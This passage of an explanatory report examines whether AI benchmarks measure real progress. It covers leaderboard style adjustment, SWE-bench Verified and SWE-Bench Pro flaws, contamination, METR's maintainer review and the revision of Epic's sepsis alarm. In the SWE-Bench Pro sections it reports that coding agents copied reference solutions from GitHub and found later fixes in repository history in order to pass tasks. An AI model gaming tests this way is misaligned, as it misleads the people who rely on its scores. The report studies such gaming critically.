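Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), β is a model's strength, z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and bulleted lists, and γ gives the effect of each difference on votes. The length entry in z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Because the regression estimates γ from all the votes, β shows roughly how a model would do against answers with the same length and formatting.

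Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, so style of this kind explained part of its success, but it still outranked most of its rivals.

Meta's version also had a distinctive tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and a tone label, assigned by another language model, to a regression that included length and formatting. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although that figure doesn't allow for differences in quality between the models that wrote them. Under the new adjustment, experimental Maverick dropped again and Claude 3.7 rose. Emojis had almost no effect once the regression included length, formatting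 and tone, so they probably weren't the reason Maverick won votes.

These adjustments reduce the benefit of padding or decorating an answer, but they can overcorrect. A longer answer may have won because it explained the reasoning, and the regression would treat part of that advantage as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials to separate the two effects. The effects of style also vary by task, and in August 2025 the operators returned their search leaderboard to unadjusted ratings for this reason. Developers can still tune for any pleasing habit that the adjustments don't cover. And if two answers have the same length, format and tone, the adjustments don't favour the correct one.

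What people do after a chat, and which models they pay for, are also evidence of usefulness. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested ranking models by their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. Those developers have real tasks and pay for the models they use, so they have reason to check whether a model works. However, Willison points out that one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

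In June 2026, Arena began ranking AI agents by users' behaviour, using signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. These measures also need checking. Until September, the "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it, so a model got no credit for making fewer mistakes. A download doesn't necessarily mean the work is correct, since a user may save a spreadsheet and find a wrong total in it a week later.

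## Coding models and SWE-bench Verified

A computer can grade coding benchmarks by running a model's code and checking the result, so the scores don't depend on visitors' opinions. The best known, SWE-bench, uses bugs that people reported and programmers fixed. In 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the version it had created, and a separate study compared that version's automated grades with the judgement of people who maintain the software.

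### How a SWE-bench task works

Open-source projects usually keep their code on the website GitHub in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes. A user who finds a bug describes it in an issue. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits, often with new tests to show that the fix works. The project's maintainers review it and, if they approve, merge it into the code.

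Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the SWE-bench benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests with and without the fix. The 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing became the benchmark's tasks.

For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a file of edits, without seeing the tests. A grading program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with others that should keep passing. The task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

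Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI paid for a review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after 93 developers had reviewed 1,699 of them. The same GPT-4o model resolved 33.2% of the subset and 16% of the original set, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. Fairer tests probably account for some of the difference, but the selected tasks may also have been easier, since 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

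The new score became a standard figure in model launches. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic put it beside their other headline numbers, and the trade press reported it as proof that a model was ready for business use. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model.

Companies did not all use the same set of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the group runs the benchmark, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks didn't run reliably. Dropping a few tasks makes little difference, but the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can matter much more. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models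 it retested rose significantly.

### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

By then progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

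One flawed task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which Python programmers use to state what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". A programmer could do this in many ways. The original developer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's test file imports a function by that name, which doesn't appear in the user's issue. If a model's patch produces the right diagram but has no `get_annotation`, the import fails, the tests in that file can't run, and the model gets no credit.

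Tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks required specific details of this kind. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the issue hadn't requested. For example, one pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark showed models only one and tested all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that was not explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

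To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the changed code. GPT-5.2 needed a short hint before it gave the exact condition that a developer had added to Django's login code. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to screen for leaks and checked its published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but they don't show how many points it added to any model's score.

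### How the errors combine

Flawed tests lower a score when they reject a correct patch, as in the pyreverse task. Contamination raises it when a model reproduces a memorized fix that it couldn't have worked out. The two errors don't simply cancel out, because having memorized the original fix is one of the few ways to pass a flawed task. If a re-tuned model passes 31 more tasks than the old version only because it has memorized their hidden requirements, its score rises by 6.2 points, and the whole rise is test-set gain rather than an improvement at fixing bugs.

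Tests can also be too weak. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an experiment called SWE-ABS, in which researchers wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and all 30 changed rank. Because the benchmark's tests wrongly reject some patches and wrongly accept others, nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

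OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work, and it stopped reporting them. Its evidence against the benchmark is strongest at the highest scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit is much weaker evidence against the earlier rise from 33% to 75%, and OpenAI says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release.

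Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring how much familiarity with a repository raises a model's score. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug, while leaving the bug and the program's behaviour unchanged. A Django class called `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect in the three models for which the researchers tested each change separately. The model that lost 14.4 points had attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so it would probably lose less on the full set.

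To test whether strange names make any code harder to follow, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, a model that had lost 11.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is a good control but a small one, because a proportionally equal fall would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Familiarity is also useful in practice. A model familiar with Django's code can help a programmer who works on Django, though that familiarity is much less useful for a company's private code.

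### Maintainers' judgement of passing patches

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. It recruited two active maintainers of the machine learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx, and one of the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

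The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis was based on the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

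They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged every one of them years earlier. Maintainers' standards vary, and METR used this figure to allow for that:

adjusted merge rate = (share of tasks on which maintainers accept the model's patch) / 0.68

A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted merge rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models averaged about 57.6% by the automated tests, 22.7% by the maintainers' raw decisions, and 33.4% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

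The 68% figure is uncertain by about 7 points because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 20 points if the true figure were 61% and about 27 points if it were 75%, so the finding would still hold.

Some rejections concerned style or the project's coding standards. In others, the maintainers found that a patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though it had passed every test. To check whether fussy reviewing explained the gap, METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still roughly half of the automated scores.

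METR's comparisons are more consistent about the size of the gap than about whether it is growing:

| Comparison | Automated score minus merge rate, in points (standard error) | Extra yearly rise in the automated score, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
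| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The right-hand column matters more here because re-tuning concerns changes in scores. If automated scores rise faster than merge rates, part of each published improvement doesn't carry over to practice. But METR calls its evidence on the trend weak. The main estimate of the difference, 9.6 points a year, is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It shrinks when METR includes only the leading models, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the score. The unadjusted difference is significant, but it's a less fair comparison because even patches as good as the human ones would get a raw merge rate of only 68%, which leaves raw merge rates less room to rise.

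The study also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. The models might not face this disadvantage in use. METR therefore does not claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human fixes. The study also covered only one scaffold and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

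### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches

METR treated failing patches as bad ones, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. To check this choice, METR had shown the maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a failing patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI, however, found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

Sampling explains much of the difference. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. Such a model solves most of the fair tasks, so unfair ones make up a large share of the tasks it fails. METR's 27 tasks came from a pilot and a later check, and METR didn't choose them for difficulty or at random. Even in a random sample of 27, one error would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%, which is above the 16.4% of the whole benchmark that OpenAI found flawed. But OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so its count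 may be too low.

OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR counted patches that failed the tests but that a maintainer would have merged. A patch for the pyreverse issue might lack `get_annotation` and also be badly written. OpenAI would count that task as flawed, but METR would not count the patch as wrongly rejected. METR's assumption was therefore reasonable for the models it studied, which failed many tasks for reasons other than flawed tests. It would be riskier for a model that scores 80%, because flawed tests could then account for most of its failures.

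### A design that could isolate re-tuning

Neither study shows that re-tuning caused the gap between benchmark scores and useful work, because neither compared the same model before and after re-tuning. METR compared two ways of judging the same patches. A model that nobody had tuned for SWE-bench could show the same gap, because tests don't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. OpenAI found that models had memorised fixes, but a model can memorise fixes from public code even if its developer wasn't trying to raise a benchmark score.

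A study that did so would start from one saved model and train two successors with equal computing power. Engineers would tune one using its SWE-bench results and improve the other on general coding work without seeing those results. All three models would then attempt the original tasks, a new set of tasks from the same projects with carefully checked tests, and a sample of current real-world issues. Maintainers would review the patches for the current issues without knowing which model wrote them, and could ask for revisions as usual. The results would split each successor's gain into its three parts. The second successor would show how much improvement the same effort could have produced without the benchmark.

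Chen and colleagues did a small part of this by changing only a repository's appearance and repeating the test on new tasks. The full design needs a developer's cooperation, since only the developer has the saved versions. Material for a real-world sample is easier to find. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public repository for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. The estimates help measure output, but they don't show whether one version of a model was better than another.

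### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The human fixes average 107 lines, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench. The researchers published 731 tasks, all from projects whose licences require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. They hoped these licences would discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks came from startups' private code.

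GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones. Contamination could explain part of that difference, but so could harder code. Deng and colleagues also held back 858 tasks from other public repositories to test for overfitting later. These are the closest thing to a fresh test set in this case, but the researchers reported no scores on them.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months because it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may reflect test conditions, since Deng and colleagues' own results put several 2025 models at around 40%. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the 731 tasks as broken,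 while human engineers counted 249.

A score of 80.3% means solving about 587 tasks. The automated review found only 531 unbroken tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 by the engineers' count. A model could pass a broken task if the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers thought was true of 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, models may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

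In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a repaired version. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on reviews. This share is far higher than OpenAI's 30%, partly because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned grading files or test environments. The engineers kept a corrected instruction only if another engineer, who had never seen the original, wrote a solution from the new text alone that passed the hidden tests.

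One task asked models to list the applications on a Mac. When a program could not read an application's name, the hidden test required "Sample", but the instruction led models to answer "Sample.app". None of the setups the researchers tried before the repair solved the task. After they added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems they tested solved it. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. If a company published this score next to one from the old version, it would be crediting its model with gains that came from the repairs.

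The repair may slightly favour Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because the researchers looked for faults by studying those two models' failures and so were more likely to notice tests that had unfairly failed them. The effect is probably small, because this method flagged only 54 tasks, and a separate check compared every task's instructions with its tests without using any model's attempts.

Dan and colleagues also found that agents had been looking up answers. In one round of checks, a leading model solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub. After the researchers blocked access to GitHub, it still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks make up 15.6% of the benchmark, a larger difference than most new models achieve over their predecessors. NIST reported in December 2025 that agents had done something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where they found later fixes in the repositories'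 own history. Version 2 cuts off the internet while the agent works and grades its patch on a clean copy of the code, but it can't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training.

The scaffold also affects some models more than others. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points, but Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Inkling's developer could raise the model's published score by more than seven points by changing the scaffold alone, which would help customers only if they switched to the same scaffold.

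### The position at the end of 2026

Developers have begun to leave SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro out of their model launches. In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared eight models on five newer coding benchmarks and included neither. But *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, still included SWE-Bench Pro after OpenAI's retraction, though its researchers had altered the test environment so that agents couldn't find the answers in a project's history.

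Newer benchmarks have some of the same faults. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch, which reduces the risk of contamination, but *TestJack* (2026) found that the instructions for 29 of them left out requirements. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) introduced 100 tasks by practising engineers, partly because the strongest agents already had similar scores near the top of other purpose-written benchmarks.

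In early September, four companies published DeepSWE scores for new models within a week: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 113 tasks, one run has a standard error of about 4 points, so the order of the top three means little. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that the companies also used different test setups and disclosed them only partly. Their comparison tables combined new results for their own models with rivals' scores from leaderboards or earlier announcements. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9%, while Meta listed it at 50.3%.

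Marie does not object to quoting a published score if the conditions match. But the comparison is unfair when a company searches for the best configuration of its own model and compares the result with a rival's older score, as in the one-sided comparison that the Delft researchers simulated. Fuller disclosure lets readers check such comparisons. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents its hardware and software and describes how it reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4. However, a score can be reproducible even if the benchmark's tests are faulty.

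Companies have also begun to disclose doubts about their own figures. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorisation to its SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar note for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Ganhotra. The same announcements included internal benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI reported a rise from 68.5% to 73.1% on one of these, Expert-SWE, without describing its tasks or how it had checked them.

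Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what they did to prevent leaks. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The rule would cover internal benchmarks too. OpenAI's two audits would not have met the rule, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could have rescored old and new models on the sound tasks alone and seen how much of a published improvement remained. To judge the remaining improvement, a buyer would also need to know how many variants the developer tried, and whether programmers who used the new version kept more of its code.

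## A hospital sepsis alarm and the rules for revising medical AI

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, followed by a revised version in 2022. Independent researchers later ran both versions on the same hospital patients. Nobody published a comparison like this for the face classifiers or the coding models.

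Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, and it damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing.

### What the alarm does and how researchers score it

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. Version 1 was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk. Each hospital chooses a threshold, the score at which staff get an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

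Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve":

AUC = P(a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it)

with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every patient with sepsis scores above every patient without it. The AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, so it doesn't show how an alarm performs at the one a hospital uses. That takes two more measures. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert. Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff have to deal with, often given as the number they must check to find one real case.

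A model with a respectable AUC can still give staff many false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 41 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the alarm catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 17% of the rest. Staff will get about 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones, so only 13% of the flagged patients have sepsis. These are roughly the figures for version 2 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where its AUC was 0.82.

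### The developer's figures and the 2021 study

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1. In 2021 a University of Michigan team including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. The team found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

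The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies and ignored scores generated after a patient met those criteria. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not call its analysis wrong.

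Michigan's result was not unique. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, although results varied widely between hospitals.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals must do first. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic added that the alarm would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

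The first argument is right about false alarms, but a threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher one would have caught even fewer than the 33% of sepsis patients caught at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold. The second argument is stronger. The 183 patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, and helping them could justify a lot of checking. But the alarm flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, about 38 for each of those patients.

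### Flagging patients whom doctors are already treating

An alarm can also score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's risk score, which triggers an alert at 12.15, and at 12.55 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the two times will credit the alarm with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor had suspected sepsis before the alert. Version 1 was open to this problem because it used antibiotics as an input.

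In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated version 1's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had begun to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

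| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same proportion as among all patients, so an alert at that stage did not indicate a higher chance of sepsis.

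Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the fall. Early in a stay, the record contains less data of any kind. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and medical history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 9 points compared with 15 for Epic's model. The scoring method may also have contributed. It used the highest score from each stay, and patients without sepsis apparently had their whole stay to reach a high score, while sepsis patients had only the hours before treatment. A live alarm has the same limitation, so the result is a fair guide to how well its alerts perform, but it may understate how well the model could rank two patients at the same point in their stays.

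### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began work on the new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. It also replaced the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

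The third change was local training. Version 1 used the same weights at every hospital, but a hospital can now tune version 2 on its own past patients before switching it on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication among the new version's inputs, so its predictions might still partly reflect what doctors are doing.

### Independent tests of the new version

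The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria in 7,401 of the visits. All four systems had tuned version 2 of the model on their own past patients. Once version 2 went live, it triggered the alerts while version 1 kept running silently, so both scored the same new patients.

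Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and version 2's from 0.82 to 0.92. When each version was set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients version 1 flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those version 2 flagged. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 from its own tests at three sites, and this time the outside results were about as good or better.

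| Version 2 at each health system | AUC | AUC before doctors began to act | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 21 |

The second column of figures repeats Kamran's check with slightly different signs of action, and version 2 lost at most 3 points. Correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site. Some of the improvement was therefore in the patients for whom an alarm is most useful.

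Epic's published figures rose modestly, from 0.76–0.83 to 0.83–0.86, but they can't be meaningfully compared because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. On the same patients, the lowest AUC among the four systems rose by 17 points and the highest by 8.

Two things could have made version 2 look better than it was. Epic had built it to predict Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues judged both versions by that definition, so some of the gain may be specific to it. The live alerts could also have influenced the labels. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

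The results also leave out some patients whom the alarm could not help. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting all of those as missed would lower the alarm's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

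Every site had tuned version 2, so the study can't separate the benefit of the new design from the benefit of local training, and a hospital that skips the tuning shouldn't expect the same results. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold, because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

Staff still get many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 with each hospital stay counted once, but only 0.62 with every score counted. When every score was counted, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

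The Sepsis-3 definition may place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A doctor reading a tidy summary probably recognises sepsis sooner than one on a busy ward, but the result suggests that a warning two hours before the Sepsis-3 onset may not be early by a doctor's standards.

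### Whether alarms change treatment or save lives

All these studies measure accuracy, but an accurate alarm doesn't help patients if staff ignore it or have already acted. A mediocre alarm may still help if it prompts someone to act sooner. The best way to find out whether an alarm helps is to show staff its alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients.

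MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, tested a sepsis alert in a trial of 598 emergency department patients. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, describes a system that alerted both the treating clinician and a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received standard care. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the system as Epic's, and the trial came out before Epic released version 2.

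So the version with the poor AUC seems to have helped patients at one hospital. Tarabichi argued that studies critical of the score had assessed it in isolation, whereas the MetroHealth team had used it to support staff who were ready to respond. But the trial was small and took place in a single emergency department. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics for sepsis patients when another hospital used the same alarm.

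There is some evidence that other alarms save lives. Scientific American reported that one program had cut sepsis deaths by nearly 20% in real hospitals, but that result is for software with its own alerts and its own way of working with staff. Many hospitals use simpler pop-up alerts, and the record of a large trial, Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care*, describes their effect on the quality of care as unknown.

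Nobody has yet shown that Epic's revision saved lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that would. Hospitals that replace version 1 with version 2 have good evidence that the alarm will be more accurate, but they must assume that this will lead to better treatment.

### The FDA's plans for changing a medical AI system

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure for checking revisions of this kind. Manufacturers normally have to apply again before making a significant change to an authorised device. They can instead describe future changes in the original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes later without applying again, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains.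 The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not legally binding, but it shows what the agency expects to see.

A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the modifications, specific enough for the FDA to judge them in advance. The maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each new hospital's records while keeping the same inputs and purpose.
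2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The tests need pass marks fixed beforehand and data kept separate from the training data.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA does not set one test for every product. The sepsis company might promise that a retrained alarm will catch at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alerts, among patients whose records neither version was trained on. If the new version passes, the company can release it. If it fails, the company should record the failure and not release that version, but it may try again. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as extending the alarm to children, would ordinarily need a new application.

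A company that retrains a failed model and retests it on the same patients ten times is tuning on its test set, even if it fixed the pass mark in advance. A sound protocol would have to limit the number of attempts or supply new patients.

### Whether the rules cover sepsis alarms in 2026

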